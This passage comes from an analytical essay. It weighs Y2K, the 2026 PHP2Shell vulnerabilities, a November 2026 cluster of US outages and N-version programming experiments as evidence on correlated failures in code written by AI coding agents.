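The remaining reply is that tests had found real faults. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped. GAO reports that the share of the US government's most important systems that were ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) dismisses reports of faults found in tests as anecdotes, because countries that did almost nothing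 had no trouble. But his argument then depends entirely on the comparison between countries, which has the problems described above.

Official figures are better evidence than anecdotes, but they don't settle how much harm the faults would have done, because a system that was not ready for 2000 might only have printed the wrong year on a report. Testing also showed that some fears were exaggerated. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail. By the end of 1999, testers expected only 0.001% to fail.

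Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, concedes in *Y2K aftermath* that the bug may have been less dangerous than it seemed and that companies may have spent too much. Large computer projects often finish late and miss things, so he finds it hard to believe that every Y2K project in the developed world finished on time and overlooked nothing important, yet there were few major problems. He still defends the spending, comparing it with buying fire insurance for a house that never burns down. Insurance companies had refused to cover Y2K losses except on almost impossible terms.

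Guenier's comparison is about whether the spending was reasonable given what people knew in 1998, which is a separate question from whether it prevented much harm. *A precautionary tale* (2002) treats Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before they know how large it is.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a post written twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs mattered for large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates. A reader who had worked on medical laboratory software in the 1990s said his team found faults that would have affected companies testing samples for millions of patients. Quiggin replied that such cases confirmed his point, and that he objected to small businesses and offices paying for checks on equipment that didn't need them. The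 evidence supports this distinction fairly well. Banks and benefit agencies had to repair their systems in advance, while many small firms could safely have waited, as long as suppliers and larger organisations made their repairs in time.

### What a quiet record shows when people prevent failures

Y2K is an example of a general problem with premise 2. We know from the historical record how much harm occurred while people were working to prevent it. To estimate how much would have occurred without that work, we also need to know what share of the harm it prevented.

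The fifty years without an unrecoverable catastrophe put an upper bound of about 6% on the annual risk, with all of society's precautions in place. Dividing by the share of catastrophes that precautions fail to stop gives the bound without them:

If precautions stop half of all catastrophes: 6% ÷ 0.5 = 12% a year

If precautions stop nine out of ten: 6% ÷ 0.1 = 60% a year

Both lines are consistent with the same history. They are upper bounds, so the true risk could be tiny in either case. But someone who doesn't know how well the precautions work can't tell from the years without a disaster how dangerous software would be if nobody took them.

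A skeptic can argue that the record of past software failures is still a good guide to future risk, because engineers will keep testing code and managers will keep paying them to do it. This holds as long as these precautions remain about as effective as before. If the amount of software grows faster than people's ability to check it, precautions will prevent a smaller share of failures, and the past record will understate the risk. The skeptic would then need evidence of how well the precautions work, as well as a count of past catastrophes.

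Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of prevention by comparing similar systems with and without it. The merchants with the old card software come close to such a comparison, because they differed from other customers mainly in not having installed the upgrade. Comparing Italy with Australia is much less reliable, since the countries differed in their equipment, when they started and how much private work went unrecorded. A better study would have copied a random sample of unrepaired systems in 1998, set the copies' clocks forward and recorded what broke. Many organisations ran such tests on their own systems, but Anderson complained that the biggest spenders often refused to share their findings. Quiggin found no serious evaluation afterwards. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and produced a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis.

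Y2K is limited evidence for the argument about recovery, whichever side is right. If Quiggin is right, the bug would never have caused a catastrophe, so the absence of one in January 2000 doesn't show that people can recover from one. If the defenders of the spending are right, years of work before the deadline prevented a catastrophe, which shows that prevention can succeed but not that people could have repaired the damage afterwards. On either view, Y2K supports the claim that organisations can recover from many small faults at once. But banks, power and telephones didn't all fail together, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether people could have recovered if they had.

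### Why Y2K was unusually easy to repair

Even as an example of prevention, Y2K was a favourable case. Before they started, engineers knew exactly what the fault was, how to fix it, and when it would cause failures, in most cases to the day. They could rehearse by setting a clock forward. Because the fault was the same everywhere, a tool that found bad dates in one bank's code could find them in another's, which is how the price per line fell so far.

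The deadline also helped people cooperate. Representatives of about 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure what the problem meant. In June 1999, 173 countries sent delegates, and he said all of them knew they had work to do. On the night, organisations had staff waiting beside their computers, and many had shut down equipment they did not need. Few software failures come with such a long warning or happen when so many technicians are already at work.

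Writers in 2026 have drawn different lessons from Y2K for AI. A skeptic may call the fear of AI "the new Y2K", as Kenneth Smith's headline did, and mean that people are worrying too much. Loeb thinks people met the Y2K challenge successfully because they took it seriously, but he is more interested in how the danger arose. Programmers shortened dates to save money, the short form became a standard, and by the 1990s even people who never touched a computer relied on systems that used it. Loeb sees the same pattern as banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry adopt AI in the name of efficiency, and says that people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it anyway. He does not claim that Y2K can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe. His comparison explains how a society comes to depend on systems with a hidden fault, but not how easily people could repair one.

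*Y2K 2.0*, by the technology writer Anil Dash (2026), uses the year 2000 bug as a warning about the security flaws that AI models can now find in widely used software. These flaws may force organisations everywhere to update their systems at about the same time. Dash also credits the quiet of January 2000 to the experts who worked on the bug, but he writes that this time nobody knows which systems have the flaws or when the deadline is. He expects that millions of apps and devices will never get an update.

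Dash worries about attackers, who search for flaws and choose when to use them. An ordinary mistake by a coding agent can cause harm without an attacker, but it shares the two features he describes. Y2K teams knew that dates were the problem, so they could search every program for them. A hospital that runs agent-written code has no such clue about where the next fault is. If reviewers and tests miss it, the staff will find out only when something breaks, so fix on failure is the only policy available for those faults.

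## Whether prevention is keeping pace in 2026

If testing and repair are the reason past software failures did not do more harm, that record is a good guide to the future only while people keep fixing faults before they do serious harm. Two episodes in autumn 2026 give some idea of how well people are doing this. In October, website owners around the world rushed to repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In November, seven large computer systems in the United States failed within six days, and a senior official blamed one of the failures on the PHP repairs.

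Neither episode is known to involve agent-written code, and the PHP flaws were more than ten years old. But AI models helped find them, and the maintainers, hosting companies and administrators who had to fix them would also have to fix many of the faults that coding agents introduce.

### How the PHP flaws became an emergency

Security researchers nicknamed two flaws in PHP "PHP2Shell". Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to run commands on a server without a password. A PHP process handles requests one after another, and when one uses too much memory, PHP skips to the end of it and cleans up before starting the next, as OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains. The first flaw arose when memory ran out while PHP was still preparing a request, because PHP then cleaned up half-finished data as if it were complete. An attacker could trigger this by uploading a file of a carefully calculated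 size. The second flaw left data from one request where the next could pick it up.

A developer working for the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, and each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs. The developers couldn't reach a consensus and let the work stall. Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reported that the Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

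The security company Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw to run code, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Another security company, Wiz, found a second route on 24 August, and OpenAI found more in September. The repair was now the PHP team's top priority but still took ten weeks. Since July the team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

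The team planned to publish the repair on 22 October, so that everyone could install it at the same time. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers appeared on internet forums, and the team brought the release forward by a day. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who had posted them apologised, saying that a contact had denied there was any embargo. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The next morning the security company Chainguard released repaired software more than six hours early, which let attackers compare the old and new code while most users were still waiting. Its chief executive defended the decision, saying he had made it after talking to other researchers.

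By then people were already looking for vulnerable servers. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the first scan by a tool named after the flaws came ten hours before the official release, although the senders labelled about a third of the early traffic from such tools as defensive. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

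The American and British cybersecurity authorities told organisations to take their systems offline if they could not install the fix immediately. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services did so, and that Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice about the flaws. Báo Mới's *Lỗ hổng PHP đe dọa an ninh mạng toàn cầu* reports that the Japanese phone company SoftBank suspended its emergency alerts, including those for earthquakes and tsunamis. Its customers temporarily lost these alerts as a precaution against a cyberattack that might not have happened.

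### What attackers did with the flaws

By the end of October, nobody had reported mass break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". The first confirmed successful attack hit a researcher's decoy servers, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

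People asked the same question about the year 2000 repairs, but this time there is a better comparison. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that were not yet showing a repaired version on 22 October. On networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% showed the repair two days after its release. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, only 13% did, rising to 23% after two weeks.

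If the patches alone had prevented mass break-ins, we would expect mass break-ins on the cloud servers that never received the patches. Some of those servers may have had a repair that IPinfo couldn't detect, because Linux distributions can fix PHP without changing its version number. Still, the difficulty of the attack likely provided much of the protection. An attacker had to know how a particular copy of PHP arranged its memory, which was hard to find out remotely without crashing the process. That is reassuring about October, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

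From 30 October, attackers used PHP2Shell against Check Point security gateways, and some deployed destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*. Others broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who decrypted a stored password inside a network affiliated with the US government, then tried passwords on every user account. Patching afterwards keeps out the next attacker but doesn't make a stolen password secret again. Any count of victims could be too low or too high, because an attacker could read a server's memory without leaving an obvious trace, and Palo Alto's researchers withdrew an earlier claim that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European government body.

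The October repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that on 19 November the PHP team released fixes for another seven critical flaws, including one that the October patch had only partly closed. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) warned that October's measures did not protect against every new line of attack, so even administrators who had followed all of that advice had to update again. A security company had used AI models to find the best known of the new flaws. *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (Blaze Media, 2026) reported that, by 24 November, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited that flaw outside a laboratory.

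### Seven outages in six days

The November outages began on the 12th with Microsoft's e-mail and office services. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* give these causes and recoveries, and Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) adds some of the figures:

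| System | Failed on | Stated cause | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | A defect dating from July in the servers that route its network traffic | Between 24 and 36 hours; engineers restored server capacity and steadied the traffic |
| US air traffic control network | 13 November | A new router in Arkansas flooded old equipment with data | Flights stopped for about four and a half hours; technicians cut two sites off from the network |
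| Workday (payroll and staff records) | 13 November | During a test of the backup site, its services connected to live databases | Into the next day; Workday shut customers out while it checked the data |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug delayed transactions | The bank fixed it by that night |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A software problem in apps that pilots use; United did not explain it further | About 150 flights left late; United resolved it the same day |
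| The NSA's classified internal network | 17 November | The agency cited routine maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed a PHP patch | Staff were still restoring it that night; IPinfo later called the outage "days-long" |
| Apple's online services | 17 November | An internal update | Several hours; Apple brought its systems back in stages |

The accounts differ on some details. IBTimes UK reported that the Microsoft outage lasted more than 24 hours, while Hindustan Times reported roughly 36. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November but warned that the ground stop had not caused all of them, while Hindustan Times reported more than 2,000. The reported causes may also change. Microsoft called its report preliminary. By 17 November the FAA's investigators had recreated the circumstances of the failure without finding its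 root cause, and the router's manufacturer said the device appeared to have worked as intended.

In Microsoft's outage, a safeguard spread the failure. The July defect did no visible harm until a routine failover, which switched Microsoft Teams from one set of machines to another, sent extra traffic through the gateway servers. About 14% of those servers were already out of action for an unrelated reason. As more stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the ones still working. That is a sensible response when one server fails, but here it overloaded the remaining servers in turn, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive.

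At the FAA, by contrast, some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout, so controllers could land the aircraft already in the air. The losses were mainly time and money.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

Officials consistently denied that an attacker or a shared fault was responsible. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the incidents were completely unrelated. The head of the FAA said there was no evidence that AI had contributed to the air traffic failure, and Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage. Senator Josh Hawley was unconvinced, saying that if it was all a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world".

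How surprising the cluster was depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently and average one a week, the chance of seven or more in a given six-day period is about 1 in 31,000, and we would expect a cluster like this roughly once in 500 years. At three a week, the chance rises to about 1.6%, and such a cluster would appear in more than half of all years. Journalists also look harder for outages once a few have made the news. The Indian Express, for example, added Workday and Apple to its list from other outlets' timelines. So the number of outages alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

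The only stated link to AI concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency's network went down after staff tried to install a patch for the PHP flaws and some systems did not restart properly. He said organisations more widely were upgrading their systems and "they're not coming back as expected in all cases". The NSA has not confirmed his account. Even if he is right, AI's role was indirect, because it helped people find the flaws and the network failed when other people installed the patch.

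Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch old systems. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Reuters could not verify the report. None of the other six organisations has publicly blamed such a patch.

### Repair work as a source of failure

The outages probably had no single cause, but five of the seven began or became serious during work meant to maintain or protect a system: Microsoft's failover, the FAA's new router, Workday's recovery test, the NSA's maintenance and Apple's update.

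The Workday case shows that recovery drills can be risky. The backup site connected to the databases that customers were using, so the drill caused an incident that itself required recovery. Practising on a copy, as technicians did in the hospital group's payroll drill, avoids this risk only if the copy cannot reach the real records.

A repair can also cause trouble when it works as intended. OVHcloud warned its customers that after the PHP fix, a script that exceeds its memory limit stops immediately and no longer runs its shutdown instructions. If a shop's program used those instructions to release stock reserved for an unfinished order, the stock could stay reserved after the update, and the owner might not connect the missing goods with a security patch.

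Skeptics can fairly point out that the affected services came back within hours or days. Technicians used familiar methods, such as cutting off a faulty site, adding capacity or checking data before letting customers return. The week therefore adds seven cases to the evidence that organisations can recover from ordinary failures, even when several large ones happen close together. Like the year 2000 bug, it is much weaker evidence about whether a society could recover from losing many essential systems at once, because no more than two of the seven failed on any one day, and the first three were working again before the next two failed.

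Failures caused by repairs may become more common as the number of repairs grows. If one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage, four times as many patches will cause four times as many outages, unless people test them better. IPinfo reports that in October and November 2026 the US government's database listed more than 17,000 new software flaws a month, compared with an average of about 4,000 in 2025. Few organisations use all the affected programs, so their workload may have grown by less. But administrators now have more reason to hurry, and a hurried patch is more likely to cause an outage.

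Some of these organisations also had fewer experienced people to do the work. Microsoft, United and the FAA had all cut jobs or offered staff money to leave. There is no evidence that the cuts caused the outages, but Liz Fong-Jones, who has worked on software resilience for twenty years, told Reuters that a system's resilience comes partly from people who know it well.

### How fast people can check and install changes

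The most encouraging evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026), which followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but the share of changes that the company later reverted (withdrew) did not rise. If review had collapsed under the extra work, we would expect more bad changes to get through and be reverted.

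This finding comes from one company, and a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. Microsoft's defect lay undetected from July to November, so anyone counting reverted changes in September would have recorded the faulty change as a success. The finding is therefore good evidence about faults that show up quickly, but weak evidence about faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

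Patching, however, appears to be falling further behind attacks. The median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, as quoted in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. The average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, according to another industry report. These figures come from security companies' own cases, but the gap is wide enough to matter even if both are somewhat wrong.

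The PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. PHP's maintainers use AI tools to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). AI has so far increased the number of reports faster than the Foundation has been able to hire people to handle them.

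Many website owners can't simply install the maintainers' security updates. In IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026), Georgios Smaragdakis, a cybersecurity professor at Delft University of Technology, says that an estimated 60% to 70% of PHP servers run versions that no longer receive regular security updates. Their owners may first have to upgrade to a newer version, which can break programs that depend on the old one.

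A large hosting company can solve this problem for its customers. OVHcloud repaired all fifteen versions of PHP it offers, including eight that had no official fix. This protected more than 6 million websites without their owners having to do anything. In October, prevention kept pace where one competent company looked after many sites, but not where each owner had to act alone.

The surge in reported flaws is also partly good news. Old flaws were there before anyone reported them, and each repair leaves one fewer for an attacker to find. If AI works through the backlog in old programs, the surge in repairs could be temporary. But coding agents are adding new code at the same time, and nobody yet knows whether tools will find its faults as quickly as agents introduce them.

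### The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Success at preventing failures might be dangerous if it encourages people to depend more heavily on software that will one day fail. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes this kind of argument about increasingly powerful AI. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet above the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so instead of breaking a few bones, she may die.

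Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false.

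They don't apply it to ordinary precautions such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. They add in a footnote that the argument would be stronger for transport if vehicles were on their way to carrying millions of people each. Most software patches resemble the checklists, but a program on which a whole country depends is rather like such a vehicle. If years of successful patching persuade every employer in a country to use one payroll system, its first unrepairable failure will do much more harm than it would have when only a few hospitals used it.

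The first premise is the easiest to challenge for software. Suppose a $10 billion failure is certain without patching, but with patching, people come to depend on the system so heavily that a failure would cost $100 billion. If the larger failure is also certain, patching is worse. But if patching leaves only a 5% chance that it ever happens, the expected cost is $5 billion, and patching is better. Skeptics have no reason to grant that an unrecoverable catastrophe is certain, and the historical record doesn't show that it is.

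Cappelen and colleagues respond to this kind of optimism by arguing that every safety measure relies on fallible people somewhere, which limits how reliable it can become, while the possible damage keeps growing. The PHP repair, with its stalled decisions, mistaken video and broken embargo, fits the claim about fallible people. The claim about growing damage is less convincing for ordinary software, because a payroll program does not become more capable of harm by itself. People choose how many employers rely on it, and they can keep an alternative.

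Another reply is that small failures teach people how to prevent larger ones. After the November ground stop, the FAA paused the installation of new routers across the country, and the PHP Foundation is changing its procedures so difficult problems reach its leaders sooner. The philosophers answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up. The warning is fair, but we can measure how fast organisations learn, for instance by checking whether the next emergency patch reaches more than 23% of cloud servers in two weeks.

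The philosophers object less to measures that also soften the fall. If someone fixed handles to the cliff, the climber would get higher, but she could also grab one on the way down, and they accept that providing handles could be a great idea. A backup that staff have practised restoring works similarly. It may encourage a hospital to rely more on its payroll program, but it also reduces the harm when the program fails.

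## Correlated faults in code written by AI agents

Even during the week of frequent failures in November 2026, no more than two large systems failed on the same day, so people repaired each one while most others kept working. Premise 3, that failures in agent-written code will resemble past failures, depends on this pattern continuing. The pattern could end if many programs start to fail at the same time, even if no single program becomes less reliable.

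### A thousand systems and one shared fault

If 1,000 computer systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten will fail in a typical year. It is very rare for more than twenty to fail in the same year. The chance that 100 fail in one year is far below one in a trillion trillion.

Now suppose that all 1,000 systems share one fault, which is their only source of failure, and that each year there is a 1% chance that something triggers it in all of them.

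| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given system fails this year | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in a typical year | About 10 | 0 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail this year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of two years without a mass failure | Practically 100% | 98% |
| Chance of fifty years without a mass failure | Practically 100% | 61% |

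The averages are identical, so measuring how reliable each system is would not distinguish the two groups. Someone who judged them by the number of years without a failure would even prefer the group with the shared fault, because nothing in it fails in 99 years out of 100.

Real systems have both independent and shared risks. If nine-tenths of each system's risk is independent and one-tenth is shared, about nine systems fail in a typical year and technicians repair them, while a mass failure happens about once in 1,000 years. The yearly record looks almost the same as it would with no shared fault.

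A record without mass failures is slight evidence against a shared fault. The chance of fifty years without a mass failure is about 100% if faults are independent and 61% if there is a shared fault with a 1% chance of causing one each year, so such a record favours independence by 1.65 to 1. A two-year record, which is about all we have for agent-written code, favours it by only 1.02 to 1.

### How short the record is

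*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, searched a snapshot from December 2024 for four of today's best-known agent tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no trace of them. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), agents spread mainly between March and October 2025, and by February 2026 between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of them. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer projects, found a rate more than twice as high.

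By the calculation behind the rule of three, two years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual risk as high as 78%. It would be unreasonable to believe the risk is near that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower must come from outside the record of agent-written code.

Counting changes instead of years can overstate how much evidence the record provides, because many changes may share the same fault. Agents started about 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 alone. If a million of those changes contain the same fault, and the rare event needed to trigger it has not happened yet, they count as roughly one trial.

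So we need to know whether separately written programs contain the same faults. Researchers have tested this directly, first on programs written by people and now on programs written by agents.

### The 1986 experiment

In the 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming as a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

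Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

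Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with more than one failure, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people independently make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers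 had already used and corrected.

### The same experiment with agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They used five agent tools with 23 underlying models and asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests, and the researchers ran these on a million inputs.

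Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Among the others, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language hardly helped. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. All of these were among the 429, so the inputs must have been nearly the same in every language.

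The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

The two experiments show that both students and agents make shared mistakes, but not which group shares more. The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs less than four times as often, so a skeptic could argue that people share more mistakes. But one very bad agent program distorts the comparison. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the individual failures in the agent experiment. A program that fails so often will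 fairly often fail alongside others by chance, which raises the expected number of joint failures and lowers the agents' ratio. Among the agents' Rust programs, which had no such outlier, about five joint failures would be expected by chance, and there were 419.

Ron and colleagues are optimistic about majority voting. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and used the majority output of each group. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

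These averages combine two very different effects. The published totals are consistent with a core of eighteen programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. If that is right, the shared fault accounts for about 157 of the 387 failures in the average program. Voting among three programs removes almost all the other failures, which come from mistakes that only one program makes. It reduces the 157 shared failures by only a sixth, to about 131, because two programs with the same wrong answer outvote a third that is right.

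However, none of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests failed on any of the million inputs. An organisation that had chosen Codex for this task would have avoided the shared mistake, although it could hardly have known that in advance.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence than a study of one specification. It used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then checked which of the remaining tests the other faulty programs failed. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs of these programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such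 as the largest numbers the problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

In the same study, voting among three programs delivered 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Using different models helped, while changing the prompt made very little difference. Even so, the best pair of models was slightly less reliable than its stronger member alone, which was right on 98% of problems.

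The researchers then read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged. An engineer looking only at the symptoms might have investigated each pattern separately.

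*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging results for skeptics. It compares programs written by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website years before such models existed. The programs were tested in pairs, and a pair failed only when both programs were wrong. On one problem, for programs that each failed about once in 10,000 tests, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program if failures were independent. Pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of AI programs about 3,340 times, and mixed pairs about 6,340 times.

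So on this problem AI programs shared fewer failures than human ones. On a second problem, at a stricter level of reliability, human pairs did better than AI pairs (2,093 times against 1,206). On a third, mixed pairs were again the best, at 407 times, compared with 212 for human pairs and 119 for AI pairs. Almeida and colleagues warn that such figures can be inflated, because at very low failure rates a single remaining fault can dominate them. But the advantage of mixing is plausible, since human and AI programs often failed different tests. On about three-quarters of the first problem's tests, 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only 2.5% of those from commercial models.

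This helps if people and agents each write a large share of the code, but it helps less if agents end up writing nearly all of it.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for shared errors outside programming. They asked 38 models questions from ten sets of tests, five times each, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. To measure how similar two models are, they compressed the models' replies to 100 unrelated prompts, because two texts that share many patterns compress into a smaller file.

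The most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. The least similar pairs therefore had about half as much excess agreement, but still had some. How much the replies differed in meaning made almost no difference to the score. Adding a second model that seems to give different answers therefore does little to guarantee that it will make different errors.

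### From shared mistakes to simultaneous outages

None of these experiments involved a deployed system. The tasks were short, with a precise specification and a known right answer, while a hospital's payroll system has unclear requirements, years of old data and connections to other systems. Nogueira and colleagues argue that programs are most likely to fail independently on contest problems, because real tasks give programmers more to misunderstand in the same way. That may be right, but real tasks also differ from one another, and programs that do different jobs have fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. The models tested are also old as of December 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes that are no more varied.

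More importantly, the experiments don't show whether programs with the same fault would fail at the same time in real use. Their programs failed "together" because the researchers gave them the same input. Suppose agents have written payroll programs for 1,000 employers, and every program crashes when an employee changes her name and her bank account in the same week. The employers will run into this fault on different days. Each will have an ordinary failure that its own technicians can repair, and the first few may warn the others. In the example of the 1,000 systems, these failures belong in the column for independent failures, even though the code is the same.

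A shared fault causes a mass failure only if something triggers it in many places at once. A date can do this, as with the Y2K bug. So can a change to a service that many programs use, such as a new format for a payment network's replies. An attacker who knows about the fault can also trigger it in many places at a time of their choosing.

The experiments support the claim that agents put the same mistakes into separate programs, but they don't show how many of those mistakes have a common trigger. Without that number, one can't infer a national blackout from 429 coincident failures. A skeptic can't assume that common triggers are rare either, since modern programs depend on many of the same outside services.

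### CrowdStrike and the uniformity of older software

The skeptic's best reply is that people have recovered from shared faults before. Before anyone used a coding agent, most office computers ran Windows and most websites ran on PHP. If uniform software made failures unrecoverable, we should have seen an unrecoverable failure by now.

The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows customers a small file of new detection rules. The rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) identified this mismatch as the most prominent of several errors behind the crash. The mismatch had existed for months without doing harm because earlier rules had not examined the twenty-first item. When the new rules did, Falcon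 tried to read beyond the end of its list, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike's checks had missed the error, and the company had sent the file to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first. More than 8 million machines crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

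CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had received it crashed before they could download the correction. Some of these recovered after repeated restarts because they stayed on long enough to download it. A technician had to start each of the others in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed that machine's recovery key.

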